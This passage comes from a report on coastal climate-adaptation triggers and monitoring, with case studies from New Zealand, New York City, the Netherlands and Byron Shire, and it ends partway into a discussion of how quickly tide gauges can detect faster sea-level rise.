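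A time-based trigger is much easier to monitor. FitzGerald suggests, for example, that councils could use the expiry date of a consent when defining a threshold. Nobody can dispute such a date, but it arrives regardless of sea conditions, so a decision made then would be more like the result of a scheduled review than a response to evidence.

The pathways for both beaches are "refined drafts". They show how a council can design triggers, but they are not evidence that the council pays for regular surveys or that anyone has declared a signal, so Thames-Coromandel cannot yet be counted as an example of use.

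Kāpiti, north of Wellington, divided the work as Hawke's Bay did. A community panel drafted what it called "strawman" thresholds, to be replaced after fuller consultation, and Kāpiti Coast District Council left triggers and signals until after the panel had finished. Residents are well placed to say what they could not tolerate, but setting a trigger also requires estimates of rates of change, lead times and budgets, which both places left for later.

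Hurunui, a district in the South Island, may be a working example. Minutes from Kāpiti Coast District Council (2023) record a participant at a May 2023 meeting of the Kāpiti panel saying that Hurunui was monitoring in order to notice signals while there was still time to plan. This was a passing remark about another council, so it is little more than a lead worth following.

### Ten years of pathways

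New Zealand researchers and officials marked ten years of adaptive pathways at a symposium in Wellington in March 2023. Lawrence (2023), in *A Decade of Dynamic Adaptive Decision-making tools in Aotearoa New Zealand*, noted that communities were still cleaning up after Cyclone Gabrielle at the time. Lawrence, Gallop and colleagues (2025) reviewed the decade in *Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation*. They found that people had applied the method to coasts, floods, infrastructure, conservation and the economy, and that it had improved the design of monitoring systems, signals, triggers and plans for staged retreat.

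These are mostly achievements in planning. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge an "implementation gap" in climate adaptation and say that concrete action in advance remains "elusive". They are describing adaptation in general, not only pathways, and they still recommend pathways as a way to close the gap. But Hawke's Bay still has this gap, even though it adopted pathways early and with expert help.

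Part of the difficulty is legal. *Inadequacy Revealed and the Transition to Adaptation as Risk Management* uses sea-level rise to argue that New Zealand's planning rules have produced static outcomes, allowing development on the coast that makes later adaptation extremely difficult. The Hawke's Bay councils also told the ministry in 2019 that they wanted better links between the Resource Management Act, under which they mainly control land use, and the Local Government Act, under which they plan their spending. If a trigger called for both a new groyne and a ban on new houses behind it, the council would have to obtain the money and change the planning rules through separate processes, which might not finish at the same time.

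If the money came first, the groyne could encourage people to build more houses at Haumoana, and the council would have to move more households when the time came to retreat. The panels had recommended groynes and gravel there for the first 50 years and managed retreat after that. Officials were concerned about such perverse outcomes, and Hawke's Bay Regional Council's *Regulatory Workstream discussion paper* made them one of its two main subjects. The case study had already called for the central government to help councils restrict building behind new defences.

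## Did New York City build the monitoring system its advisers proposed?

There is no sign that it did. The New York City Panel on Climate Change, a group of experts who advise the city, proposed a monitoring programme with trigger points in 2010. It returned to the idea in 2015 and published a fuller design in 2019, but its 2024 report has no chapter on the subject. Meanwhile, the city began building large coastal defences without waiting for a trigger. Hurricane Sandy, which flooded the city in October 2012, seems to have prompted that work far more than any indicator did.

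### A diagram from the Thames

The city set up the panel in 2008, and the panel's first full report recommended "flexible adaptation pathways" for roads, power lines, sewers and other infrastructure. *Adopting a risk-based approach* (Yohe and Leichenko, 2010) describes the pathways as sequences of strategies that change as people learn more about the climate. Yohe and Leichenko adapted their main diagram from an April 2009 version of the Thames Estuary 2100 plan.

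The diagram compares risk over time with the level of risk that society will accept. If the city carries on as before, risk soon passes that level. Fixed standards delay this, and a flexible pathway delays it longer because officials keep adjusting the works. But risk stays acceptable indefinitely only if governments also cut greenhouse gas emissions.

The panel had good reason to want flexibility, because its sea-level projections for the 2080s varied widely. Its central range was a rise of 12 to 23 inches (30 to 58 cm). In a second scenario, with rapid melting of ice in Greenland and West Antarctica, the rise was 41 to 55 inches (104 to 140 cm).

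Yohe and Leichenko wanted the city to take in new findings at regular intervals, which resembles the scheduled reviews in London and the Netherlands. The report's chapter on measurement went further. Jacob, Blake and colleagues (2010), in *Indicators and monitoring*, wanted indicators that would warn officials when a choice between pathways was becoming urgent. They proposed four groups:

| What to monitor | Examples |
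|---|---|
| The physical climate | Sea level, downpours, extreme winds |
| Effects on the city | Flood insurance claims, ferry and subway interruptions, beach erosion |
| Adaptation measures | Building permits in flood zones, ratings of the city's bonds |
| New research | Revised projections, methods that work in other cities |

Much of the data already existed. The federal tide gauge at the Battery, at the southern tip of Manhattan, has monthly records from 1856. City agencies and other bodies were tracking most of the effects the panel listed, although nobody was tracking beach erosion. But they usually collected the figures for other purposes. The transport department, for example, recorded road closures but not rainfall, so its records could not show whether heavier rain was closing more roads.

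One of the most useful proposals was to count the building permits issued each year in two areas, the present coastal flood zone and the larger zone expected by the 2080s. The city issues the permits itself, so the count would be cheap. If the number rose in the larger zone, officials would know decades before the flood zone expanded that they were allowing more people to move into danger.

Jacob and colleagues wanted scientists and the people who run the infrastructure to agree on the trigger values through a documented process, and did not set any themselves. They also doubted that anyone could soon work out how a given change in the climate would affect risk, and expected the indicators at first to show little more than whether the climate was following the projections. New York therefore began with a method for choosing triggers but no actual triggers, much as Hawke's Bay later did.

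The panel recognised that someone had to run the system, and proposed a central data centre that would combine climate records with the agencies' figures and publish the results online. Jacob and colleagues warned that without suitable institutions, monitoring would "at best occur on an ad hoc basis" or fade as the public turned to other concerns.

### Subways, power cuts and bond ratings

In 2015 the panel again discussed how to establish such a system, according to CIESIN's *New York City Panel on Climate Change (NPCC) 2015 Report Chapter 6* (2015), a summary by a Columbia University data centre that contributed to the chapter. *Indicators and Monitoring* (Blake, Jacob and colleagues, 2019) proposed the fullest version, the New York City Climate Change Resilience Indicators and Monitoring System, or NYCLIM.

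NYCLIM would track changes in the climate, their effects, the people and places most exposed, and the measures meant to protect them. Blake and colleagues asked the city to have one of its agencies and an academic partner run the system. The two would collect and store the data, consult residents, find staff and money, and publish periodic reports for officials who decide policy and spending.

The panel concentrated on transport and energy, partly because it had little time and the data were easier to get. This was a sensible way to start, but as a result the most developed indicators measured how well services coped with bad weather. They would have been less helpful for deciding when to raise a sea wall.

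Some of the proposed indicators measured how one service depends on another. For example, analysts could divide the time it takes to restore electricity by the time it takes to restore the subway that uses it. If the power returns after six hours and the trains after nine, the ratio is about 0.67. If the trains take twelve hours, it falls to 0.5, which suggests that the subway has problems besides the power loss. The city could use this ratio to decide where to spend money on repairs and spare parts.

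Even these figures would be hard to obtain. Agencies are often reluctant to release data on failures, and the power company's outage counts relied mostly on customers' reports, which some customers may be unable to make and others may make several times. Blake and colleagues expected new electricity meters to help. They also warned that causes other than the weather affect most measures of performance, so a rise in subway delays might reflect old signals rather than a changing climate.

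The city's credit rating is harder to defend as an indicator. Blake and colleagues reasoned that independent experts produce ratings consistently, and that a lower rating could be a sign of financial damage from climate change. But New York's rating had stayed in the AA category since 2007, through a financial crisis and Sandy, so it is unlikely to give early warning of a smaller flood.

Blake and colleagues took the steady rating as evidence that the city's finances were resilient, and the city's large and varied tax revenue supports that conclusion. But the rating agencies also assumed that the federal government would help pay for recovery. A good rating can therefore reflect confidence in federal aid as well as in the city's own preparations, and it is a poor guide to how many homes would flood.

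The largest gap was in linking measurements to decisions. In 2010 the panel said that monitoring should supply triggers for decisions about resilience. By 2019 it had greatly extended the list of things to measure but had not settled what anyone should do when the measurements changed. It still listed as a subject for future research how far indicators could be linked to such decisions.

### A pilot and a task force that stopped meeting

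For a time the project seemed to be making progress. Solecki and Rosenzweig, who had both worked on the panel's 2019 report, wrote in *Indicators and monitoring systems for urban climate resiliency* (2020) that a pilot for New York was "under development". They said that panel scientists were developing it with members of the city's Climate Change Adaptation Task Force, which brings together city agencies and the organisations that run transport, energy and other services.

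The task force then stopped meeting. City law requires it to meet at least twice a year, but *NPCC4*, the introduction to the panel's fourth assessment (Balk, Braneon and colleagues, 2024), reports that the city had not convened it since 2021. The panel met with it only once during that assessment, online in November 2021, with about 150 people attending. City officials instead formed a group of about 16 people from eight agencies to work with the panel. This group may have been more practical for reviewing draft chapters, but it was much smaller than the task force, which was supposed to help build the monitoring system.

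Blake and colleagues had also expected the fourth assessment to set up the monitoring system, NYCLIM, and then evaluate it. The new panel instead wrote six main chapters, on extreme weather, flooding, climate justice, health, energy and planning for the city's future. Balk and colleagues mention the earlier panel's request for better ways to track vulnerable communities and the electricity network, but do not mention NYCLIM.

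The new panel had other urgent problems. The pandemic began as it was forming, and in 2021 the remnants of Hurricane Ida killed 13 people in the city. Its members were volunteers, and after they started work the city took almost three years to find the money to administer and produce their report. With so little support, the panel was in a poor position to run a permanent monitoring service.

Solecki and Rosenzweig had described this difficulty. University researchers can help design indicators and analyse the results, but they seldom have the staff or money to keep monitoring for decades. Government agencies are better suited to that, provided somebody pays them for the extra work. Some American cities funded sustainability indicators in the 1990s but lost interest when other demands arose.

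The panel wanted NYCLIM to include regular reports and an online database, so a working version should be easy to find, though an unpublished one might exist inside an agency. New York passes only part of the first test from the start of this report. Federal and local agencies still collect many of the basic measurements, and the panel's website publishes data and summaries of its findings. But there is no evidence that anybody regularly combines the measurements and compares them with agreed thresholds for action.

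The city has monitored some individual programmes well. One of them paints roofs white to reflect sunlight. Researchers compared treated and untreated roofs, and recorded a surface temperature of 170°F (77°C) on one black roof during a heatwave. Roofs are much easier to monitor than a coast, because a painted roof cools within a day and a single programme controls the painting. Officials can also use the results directly to decide whether to paint more roofs.

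The City of New York's *PlaNYC Progress Report 2025* (2025) tracks the roof programme differently, reporting that nearly 100 people had completed training since 2023, against a goal of giving 250 people paid work experience by the end of 2026. It lists a milestone, the responsible agency and the funding status for each action. This is useful for monitoring the city's promises and covers part of the panel's third group of indicators, but it does not show when a coastal defence will stop being good enough.

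### Updating a forecast is a different job

The panel's duty to provide projections has a firmer basis in law. Local Law 42 of 2012 made the panel a permanent part of city government and requires it to recommend new or existing climate projections within a year of each major report by the UN's climate panel, and at least once every three years. The city panel's full reports have come out four or five years apart, with shorter reports on climate risk in between.

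These updates project the city's climate in the 2050s or 2080s. Monitoring tied to decisions must also show how close an existing wall, tunnel or neighbourhood is to its limit and whether the city has to act now. The panel could meet every deadline for its projections without determining either.

The *New York City Panel on Climate Change 2019 Report* (2019) includes a comparison by Blake and colleagues of temperatures in Central Park from 1971 to 2017 with the range the panel had projected for the 2020s. The observed winter rise fell in the middle of the range, but the summer and annual rises were below nearly all of the projections. The panel kept using its 2015 projections in the report.

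That was probably right. The temperature record ended before the decade it was compared with, so some of the expected warming had yet to happen. Jacob and colleagues had also warned in 2010 that a few years of observations are usually a poor reason to change a long-term projection. But the case shows why an indicator needs an agreed response, because the panel found a difference and had no rule for deciding whether it was large enough to matter.

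State law requires New York's environment department to adopt official sea-level projections, update them at least every five years, and consider the city panel's figures each time, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. A new projection from the panel can therefore affect rules well outside the five boroughs, even if no city agency has changed a plan.

### What Sandy changed

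The city published its main resilience plan, *A Stronger, More Resilient New York*, in June 2013, less than eight months after Sandy. The panel's monitoring proposal was three years old by then, and the panel published two more versions over the next six years.

Solecki and Rosenzweig describe the 2013 plan's "core" measures for the contents of buildings, which include raising or otherwise protecting electrical equipment, heating, lifts and emergency generators. These measures don't keep water out of a neighbourhood, but they can prevent a flooded basement from making a building uninhabitable for months. The two scientists also suggested counting the homes in the flood zone that had adopted them, to show how far the plan had been carried out.

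The larger coastal works have taken much longer. In February 2015 the city announced it would go ahead with a $335 million flood protection system for Manhattan's Lower East Side and a shoreline programme of about $100 million. ENR's *New York City Moves Forward With Plans to Defend Against Climate Change* (2015), an article in a construction trade magazine, linked the announcement to the panel's new report, which projected that the sea could rise by as much as 6 feet (1.8 m) by 2100. The report gave the mayor an occasion to announce the works and an argument for them, but they were part of a resilience plan that the city already had.

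By May 2025 the environmental protection department had taken over the first section of the scheme, now called East Side Coastal Resiliency, and had hired a supervisor and crew to operate it. These are physical works of the kind the fourth test requires, and they came roughly twelve years after the storm. The delay shows how long a city can remain exposed if it waits for a disaster before starting. It is not necessarily a sign of neglect, because rebuilding and protecting a dense part of Manhattan is difficult.

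If a flood like Sandy had a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, the chance of at least one more during those twelve years would be about 11 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, it would be about 22 per cent.

The damage from Sandy in 2012 cannot be blamed on the lack of a monitoring system, which the panel had proposed only two years earlier. Even if the city had set a trigger in 2010 and found that the sea had already passed it, a twelve-year project would not have been finished before 2022. A tide gauge also could not have predicted the year of the storm. A trigger might have led the city to start the work earlier, or to protect places that Sandy happened not to damage.

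A disaster can also bring in federal money, although Blake and colleagues explain that a city often has to cover the first costs of recovery itself and wait, sometimes for years, to be reimbursed. The federal government also funds work before disasters, and in 2024 the city applied for grants to build two "cloudburst" projects, which store or absorb water during sudden heavy rain. But a reading at the Battery does not release money as a declared disaster can, so a trigger would have required officials to make a decision with no obvious way to pay for it.

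In its 2025 report, New York City acknowledged that large areas were still vulnerable to coastal storms. It was asking Congress to fund a regional protection plan by the US Army Corps of Engineers, and had convened experts in finance, law and property to suggest other sources of funding. The Bureau of Coastal Resilience, which the city created in 2023 to lead this work, had 12 staff. The bureau's work includes preparing crews to deploy new defences before a storm, so the city will have operational triggers even if it never adopts strategic ones.

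### Can construction rules replace triggers?

Updated projections have affected New York most directly through rules for new construction. Balk and colleagues report that the city built the panel's 2015 projections into its resilience programmes and regulations. The mayor's office published Climate Resiliency Design Guidelines in April 2018, and the city has since changed its coastal zoning. Under rules like these, engineers can add the expected sea level rise when they set the height of a new pumping station or electrical room.

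A design rule has a large advantage over a trigger because new projections become part of ordinary design work, so nobody has to notice a signal, call a meeting and win a vote each time. Adapting a building to a new projection also usually costs less while the building is still being designed. For a school or fire station that the city is going to build anyway, a good design rule may be enough.

Updated projections help the designers of new buildings, but they are less useful for buildings that already exist. A building designed in 2010 to last until the 2080s might have an allowance of 23 inches for sea-level rise, the top of the panel's central range at the time. In the panel's scenario of rapid ice melt, the sea would rise between 19 and 29 inches by the 2050s, so the allowance could be used up about thirty years early. The building's owner would need somebody to compare the allowance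 with the actual sea level and say when to act.

Design rules also depend on when the projections were last updated. The panel kept its 2015 figures in 2019 and adopted new ones for temperature and rainfall in 2024. A drain designed in 2023 would have used eight-year-old rainfall projections. The delay does little harm if the new figures are similar, but if they differ, a drain built to the old ones may stay in the ground for most of a century.

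The city has been slow to write flood standards for shoreline structures. It promised minimum standards by 2026, but in May 2025, with about 20 months left, the responsible bureau had drafted a request for proposals and had not started choosing a contractor. Until the standards exist, owners of old seawalls have less guidance than designers of new buildings behind them.

The city also can't use a design rule to decide whether to protect a whole district. Even if every new block in a low-lying neighbourhood has a raised entrance, the surrounding streets, subway stations and older houses can still flood. At some point the city has to choose between building a larger defence, making repeated repairs and helping people move. Engineers working on separate buildings have no authority to make that choice, and each new block may make it more expensive to help people move.

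New York's rules are therefore a reasonable substitute for many small triggers, but not for the strategic ones, which the panel could still supply. The panel continues under new co-chairs and has already identified topics for a fifth assessment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office of Climate and Environmental Justice's *New York City Panel on Climate Change (NPCC)*. Without building all of NYCLIM, the city could use readings from the Battery to work out a trigger for each of its main coastal defences, and recalculate it whenever the panel changes its projections.

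## Which triggers were crossed, and what happened then?

New York has no strategic triggers to cross, and most of the large ones elsewhere are not due to be crossed yet. Smaller and older triggers provide more evidence. The Dutch have measured their beaches every year and added sand where the coast retreated. Many Dutch dikes have also crossed legal limits, and work on them is proceeding slowly. Storm barriers close when forecasts require it, although in 2025 the Dutch could not show that the one protecting Rotterdam was reliable enough. The council in Byron Shire, Australia, expected owners to give up buildings on an eroding coast and ended up in court.

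### How the Dutch measure a beach

Since 1990 the Dutch government has tried to hold the sandy coast roughly where it was in that year. In 1993 the minister adopted a reference line, the *basiskustlijn*, for most of this coast. Engineers had estimated the coast's 1990 position from its trend over the preceding years, so that one stormy winter would not distort the line.

The waterways agency checks the coast against this line every year. Rijkswaterstaat's *Kustlijnkaarten 2024* (2024) explains the method:

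1. Surveyors measure the height of the sand along 1,475 fixed lines that run across the beach. Most of these profiles start about a kilometre out to sea and end at the first row of dunes.
2. On each profile, analysts take the sand in a horizontal slice between the foot of the dunes and a few metres below sea level. They convert it into a single position, which counts as that year's coastline.
3. They fit a straight trend to the positions of the last three to ten years and extend it to the next 1 January.
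4. They compare the result with the reference line. If the coastline is on the landward side, it has crossed the line.

The calculation in the second step is simple:

coastline position = area of sand in the slice ÷ height of the slice

If the slice is 8 m high and contains 640 square metres of sand in cross-section, measured from a fixed post, the coastline is 80 m from the post. When a storm drags 40 square metres of sand from the upper beach into shallow water, the beach looks narrower, but the coastline stays at 80 m because the sand is still in the slice. If a current carries the same sand out of the slice for good, the coastline moves back to 75 m. The method therefore ignores much of the sand movement that would otherwise cause false alarms.

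The trend gives some warning of a crossing. If that coastline is retreating by 4 m a year and a survey in early summer finds it at 80 m, it is still 1 m on the safe side of a reference line at 79 m. The trend puts it at 78 m six months later, so the analysts report the crossing before it happens. When contractors add sand inside the slice, the old trend no longer fits the measured positions. The analysts then need three new surveys to calculate a new trend, and until they have them, they assume that the beach is eroding as fast as it did before.

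### From the survey to the dredger

On 1 January 2024 the coastline was landward of the reference line on 106 profiles, or 7.2 per cent, which is below the agreed maximum of 10 per cent. Some of these beaches had already received sand since the survey. At the north-western end of the northern island of Ameland, contractors added more than 3 million cubic metres in 2023, mostly after that year's survey.

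Rijkswaterstaat's *Uitgangspunten totstandkoming suppletieprogramma Kustlijnzorg* (2026) says planners look for places where they expect a crossing within five years of the programme's start. They plan to add sand there unless they expect the beach to recover on its own, have agreed with local people to let the coast move, or consider the crossing too small to justify the work. If flood safety is at stake, the agency always adds sand.

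The exceptions seem to work as intended. At the Boschplaat, on the island of Terschelling, the agency had accepted erosion for years. It now expects crossings in two places and no natural supply of sand, so Rijkswaterstaat's *Geactualiseerd suppletieprogramma 2026* (2026) schedules 3.5 million cubic metres for 2027–28. Contractors had added sand to the island only once before, in 1993. At Breezand, in the south-west, the agency reduced the planned volume because currents had brought in more sand than expected. Scheveningen, The Hague's seaside resort, has needed new sand three times since engineers strengthened its seafront in 2009–2011, and is due for more in 2026–27.

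The results over the last four years are good. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Jaarverslag en Slotwet Deltafonds 2025* (2026), the annual report on the Delta Fund, gives the share of the coast on the seaward side:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaward of the line | 91% | 93% | 94% | 94% |
| Landward of the line | 9% | 7% | 6% | 6% |

The volume of sand added has been less steady. The policy called for an average of 12 million cubic metres a year from 2001 and 11 million from 2020, partly to raise the deeper sea bed as the sea level rises. Contractors added 4.5 million in 2024 and 9.7 million in 2025, though one table in the annual report repeats the 2024 figure for 2025. If they add the 8.5 million the ministry expects in 2026, they would need to add more than 21 million in 2027 to reach the 44 million planned for 2024–2027.

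Some of this unevenness is deliberate. Contractors have two years to complete each job, which lets them use their ships efficiently and reduces the price. But a shortfall in deep water would take much longer to show up in the beach surveys, so the good coastline figures do not prove that the agency is adding enough sand overall.

The sand is also cheap by the standards of flood defence. The ministry pays for it from the budget for operating, maintaining and renewing the main water system, which also covers storm barriers and sluices. That budget was €419 million in 2025, so the sand for about 294 km of coast cost less. If planners misjudge a beach, they can add more sand a few years later.

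Dutch coastal management passes all four tests from the first section. The agency has kept up its surveys since the 1960s, recognises when a trigger has been crossed, uses the crossings to choose where to add sand, and gets the sand delivered. No plan in the Thames Estuary, Hawke's Bay or New York has such a complete record, but each Dutch decision is small.

### The line has moved too

A government can also respond to a crossing by moving the line, as the Dutch did at eight places in 2012. *Basiskustlijn 2012* explains that the old line there was too far out to sea to hold, that the beaches were not steadily eroding, and that nothing important was at risk. The agency was already taking no action on crossings at these places. The government revised the line at eight more places in 2017 and eleven in 2023, in some cases to match a coast that engineers had built outwards.

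These changes can improve the figures even where no sand is added. On Schiermonnikoog, another northern island, the 2023 revision removed all the remaining crossings on an eroding stretch. The assessment of 1 January 2024, which matches the ministry's 93 per cent for 2023, used the revised line, so part of the improvement from 91 per cent may come from the revision.

Another change in 2023 made the test slightly stricter. The sea had risen since the government set the line, so analysts raised the whole slice by 9 cm. On a sloping beach, a higher slice contains less sand. If the beach drops 1 m in every 50, the calculated coastline moves about 4.5 m inland. The revisions therefore do not look like a systematic attempt to hide erosion, and there is little use in keeping a trigger line that nobody intends to defend. As a safeguard, the agency publishes each revision and its reasons.

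Maintaining the coast with sand may not stay cheap. *Uncertain Accelerated Sea-Level Rise, Potential Consequences, and Adaptive Strategies in The Netherlands* (van Alphen, Haasnoot and Diermanse, 2022) multiplies the rate of sea-level rise by the area of the coastal zone, 4,000 square kilometres, so each extra millimetre of rise a year requires another 4 million cubic metres of sand annually. *Sedimentbehoefte Nederlands kustsysteem bij toegenomen zeespiegelstijging* (2023) puts the total need at 1.9 billion cubic metres if the sea rises 1 m by 2100. The present programme would supply about 1.1 billion in a century. Routine decisions about sand could eventually become strategic ones about which beaches to keep.

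### Dikes that failed a new standard

Dutch law divides the main flood defences into 237 sections and sets two limits for nearly all of them, which are very close to the trigger and threshold described in the first section. Staatsblad (2016), the official journal of laws, defines the alert value as the yearly probability of flooding above which the minister must be told. The other limit, the *ondergrens*, is the highest probability the law accepts. The alert value is usually stricter, to leave time for improvements.

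Suppose a dike's legal limit is a flood probability of 1 in 1,000 a year and its alert value is 1 in 3,000. If the probability doubles every 25 years, the manager has about 40 years between the alert and the limit. That is enough time for a large project if somebody notices when the alert value is crossed.

The managers, mostly water boards, must assess their dikes at least every twelve years. If a dike does not meet the standard, they must describe the measures they will take (Staatscourant (2023)). They can also enter the dike in the national Flood Protection Programme, which ranks projects by urgency. The water boards' half of the costs came to about €239 million in 2025, and the law requires the state to pay the rest. But the common deadline for meeting the standards is 2050, and a dike falling below its standard does not oblige anyone to start building by a particular year.

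The first national assessment under these rules ran from 2017 to 2023. *Landelijk veiligheidsbeeld primaire keringen* (2023), by the national inspectorate ILT, reports that nearly 150 of the 237 sections (62 per cent) did not meet the legal standard. Usually only part of such a section needs strengthening.

In 2017 the Dutch government introduced a new kind of standard, based on the probability and consequences of a flood. Many dikes were already below it, which does not mean that most had suddenly become weaker. These dikes never had the warning period that the alert value is supposed to provide. The government could reasonably say that the standards were written with 2050 in mind and that there was still time to meet them.

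The calculated probabilities also need care when officials use them to decide which dike is most urgent. *Oplegnotitie analyse grote overstromingskansen* explains that assessors stop once more analysis would not move a section into a different category, so the category may be right even if the probability behind it is not believable.

### Twenty-three kilometres a year

The Flood Protection Programme brought about 230 km of dike up to standard in its first ten years. The ministry's latest estimate of the remaining work is 1,366 km, give or take 10 per cent:

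| | Distance |
|---|---|
| Average pace in the first ten years | 23 km a year |
| Pace needed from 2026 to 2050 | 49 to 60 km a year |

At the old average pace, the last dike would be ready around 2085. That average is a slightly harsh measure of the dike programme, because the first years went mostly on preparation and planners expected a faster pace later. But Nationaal Deltaprogramma, in its summary of the plan for 2025, also said the pace had to rise. In September 2024 the cabinet said in its letter in the Delta Programme that it was re-evaluating the dike programme to make sure the dikes would be ready in time.

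There are some signs that dike work is speeding up. According to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, work began on eight dike projects in 2025 and eleven were completed. The ministry spent €876 million on flood-safety investments against a budget of €560 million, because it had scheduled more work than it could pay for, expecting the usual delays, and fewer occurred. However, it will deduct the Delta Fund overspending from the money for 2026. Other projects fell behind because of permits, redesigns or a shortage of staff.

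An older programme is better evidence that construction eventually follows when a trigger is crossed. It covers dikes and dunes that failed national tests in 2001 and 2006, and has a budget of about €2.9 billion. By the end of 2025, about 25 years after the first tests, 86 of its 87 projects met the legal safety standard. The last, along the Markermeer north of Amsterdam, was under construction and due to be finished in 2027. The tests were scheduled reviews, however, so they do not show that continuous monitoring of the dikes would have worked.

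The government may respond differently on the northern islands. In Rijkswaterstaat's *Reacties consultatie suppletieprogramma 2026* (2026), a participant in the consultation on sand nourishment reports that the minister intends to lower the flood standard there, and that a project to strengthen the dike and dunes on Schiermonnikoog is on hold as a result. A lower standard may be sensible for a place with few residents. It would also let a failing dike pass without any work, so the government should publish its reasons before changing the standard.

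### When the gates have to close

Closing a storm barrier is the clearest example of an operational trigger. At the Thames Barrier, staff compare the forecast tide with the river's flow to decide whether to close the gates, and they have closed them more than 200 times. At the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam, a computer starts the closure when it forecasts that water in the city will reach 3 m above the Dutch reference level. The decision takes hours, the operator already has the equipment and staff, and the main disadvantage is a delay to ships.

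But a closure rule is only useful if the gates close. Dutch law allows the Maeslant barrier to fail to close at most once in every 100 attempts. On 1 October 2025, the date of the annual check, technical faults prevented the ministry from showing that the barrier met this limit. The nearby Hartel barrier had an estimated failure rate of 1 in 4, against a limit of 1 in 10, because of a fault in the control system for its lock gates. Four of the six Dutch storm barriers met their standards, compared with all six in 2023.

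From mid-January 2026, the operators kept the lock gates closed as a simple temporary solution to the Hartel fault until engineers could repair the system. More than three months of the storm season had passed between the check and this measure. The ministry planned to analyse the problems at the Maeslant barrier further in early 2026.

These barriers have a legal standard, one operator and a permanent budget, but the operator still let two of them fall short of the standard. Postponed maintenance may be part of the explanation. Its value across the main water system rose from €190 million at the end of 2021 to €377 million at the end of 2025, although only €30 million of the 2025 total counted as overdue. The ministry blames specific faults, so the link is uncertain.

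More frequent closures would make reliability much more important. The Maeslant barrier's designers expected it to close about once a decade. Van Alphen and colleagues estimate three closures a year if the sea rises 1 m, and 30 if it rises 1.5 m. Even a barrier that exactly meets its legal limit would then fail far more often:

| Sea-level rise | Closures | Average time between failures at 1 in 100 |
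|---|---|---|
| None (design) | 1 in 10 years | 1,000 years |
| 1 m | 3 a year | 33 years |
| 1.5 m | 30 a year | 3 years and 4 months |

A failed closure does not always cause a flood, because the dikes behind the barrier also hold back water. But to solve this problem, the government would have to make the barrier more reliable, raise the dikes, allow higher water before closing, or build something else, because following the closure rule more carefully would not solve it. Most of these options are strategic decisions.

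### A retreat that ended in court

In all the Dutch cases a public authority does the work, but Byron Shire, on the coast of New South Wales, tried to make private owners respond. In 1988 the council adopted a policy of planned retreat, under which it approved new buildings near the beach on condition that the owner would move or remove them once the eroding edge of the land came within a set distance. In principle this was an excellent trigger, because anyone could measure the distance and each owner had accepted the condition in advance.

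The best-known dispute began after storms in 2009 damaged a sandbag wall in front of a property at Belongil Beach. The owners, the Vaughan family, wanted to repair it, and the council went to the state's Land and Environment Court to stop them. The council's case was weak because it had approved the wall in 2001 as a temporary measure. The two sides settled in 2010 on terms that allowed the wall to be restored.

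The court therefore never decided whether the council could make an owner leave. Because the dispute was about a wall, it is weak evidence about the retreat condition. Judging that condition would require the individual building consents and the erosion surveys, which would show how many houses had reached the set distance and whether the council ever ordered any of their owners to leave.

The conflict arose because owners at Belongil stood to lose their houses, and a wall was much cheaper than moving, while Dutch taxpayers hardly notice the cost of another load of sand. The temporary wall also gave the owners a reason to expect protection, which made the council's long-term policy harder to enforce.

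### Is it the money, the law or the owner?

The cases differ in several ways that could explain the results:

| | Sand on Dutch beaches | Dutch dikes | Closing a barrier | Byron Shire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of responding | Low, but repeated | High | Very low | A house |
| Legal duty | Hold the line, with exceptions | Assess, report and plan measures | Reliability limits in Dutch law | Condition of the building consent |
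| Standing budget | Yes | Yes, shared | Yes | None for the owner |
| Who has to act | One agency | Mostly water boards | One operator | Each owner |
| Who bears the loss | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | Ships, briefly | The owner |
| Result | Sand added | Works follow, slowly | Gates close, but reliability fell | Dispute and settlement |

The dikes are the most useful comparison because they are expensive and have many managers, yet work on them still follows when a trigger is crossed. A trigger can therefore lead to action without a cheap response or a single owner, although both may affect the speed. Byron Shire had a legal condition but no public money for the owners, which suggests that a legal duty is not enough when one household bears the loss. The Dutch barriers show that even a legal duty and a standing budget do not guarantee good maintenance.

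Hawke's Bay and the Thames broadly fit this pattern, since in both places much of the cost would fall on private owners.

However, four cases are too few to show which of the five features matters. If each is either present or absent, they can combine in 32 ways, and most of them occur together here. For example, nearly all of them favour action on Dutch beaches and nearly all work against it in Byron Shire. The Dutch successes also come from a single country with a long history of floods and unusually strong water institutions. That history could have produced the laws, the budgets and the works.

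The features may also have little to do with triggers. In Hawke's Bay, councillors approved the Clifton sea wall without a trigger. Rijkswaterstaat might add sand to eroding beaches even if nobody had drawn a line in 1990. The line probably helps the agency choose between beaches and makes neglect easier to see, but it does not seem to be why the work is funded.

Comparing Dutch water boards with each other would be a better test than another foreign example. They all work under the same law and funding scheme, and all must assess their dikes. If some boards strengthen failed dikes much faster than others, the reason must be something other than the alert value or the national subsidy.

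## How early can monitoring show that the sea is rising faster than planned?

Analysts may need two or three decades of tide gauge readings to confirm that sea level rise has sped up, because the sea rises by only a few millimetres a year and its average level can change by several centimetres from one year to the next. A large barrier then takes another 20 to 30 years to plan and build, so an authority that waits for this confirmation may finish it too late. By comparison, Dutch surveyors can detect a retreating beach within a few years because it moves by metres.

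### Why a tide gauge hides a change

A tide gauge measures the height of the water relative to the land it stands on. Averaging a year of readings removes the effects of waves and daily tides, but not those of the weather. Strong westerly winds, for example, push water against the Dutch coast. *Zeespiegelmonitor 2022*, the official report on Dutch sea level (Stolte, Baart and colleagues, 2023), puts the variation from year to year at about 10 cm either way. At 3 mm a year, the sea takes about 33 years to rise 10 cm.

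The Moon adds a slower variation, because the direction in which its orbit tilts turns full circle every 18.6 years. This changes the tides and slightly changes the average sea level. Keizer, Le Bars and colleagues (2023), in *The acceleration of sea-level rise along the coast of the Netherlands*, estimated that the cycle raises and lowers the Dutch average by about 14 mm. It therefore raises the sea by about 28 mm over the 9.3 years from its lowest point to its highest, or about 3 mm a year.

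That is as fast as the long-term rise, so a nine-year record could show the sea rising at double its true rate or hardly rising at all, depending on the year it began. Slow changes in the wind can also raise or lower Dutch sea level by one or two centimetres over 20 to 50 years.

### How long a faster trend takes to emerge

To estimate the rate of rise, analysts can fit a straight line through the yearly averages. The standard error is the typical size of the error in the slope of that line. For n yearly values that scatter around the line with a standard deviation of σ, it is:

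standard error = σ ÷ √(n(n² − 1) ÷ 12)

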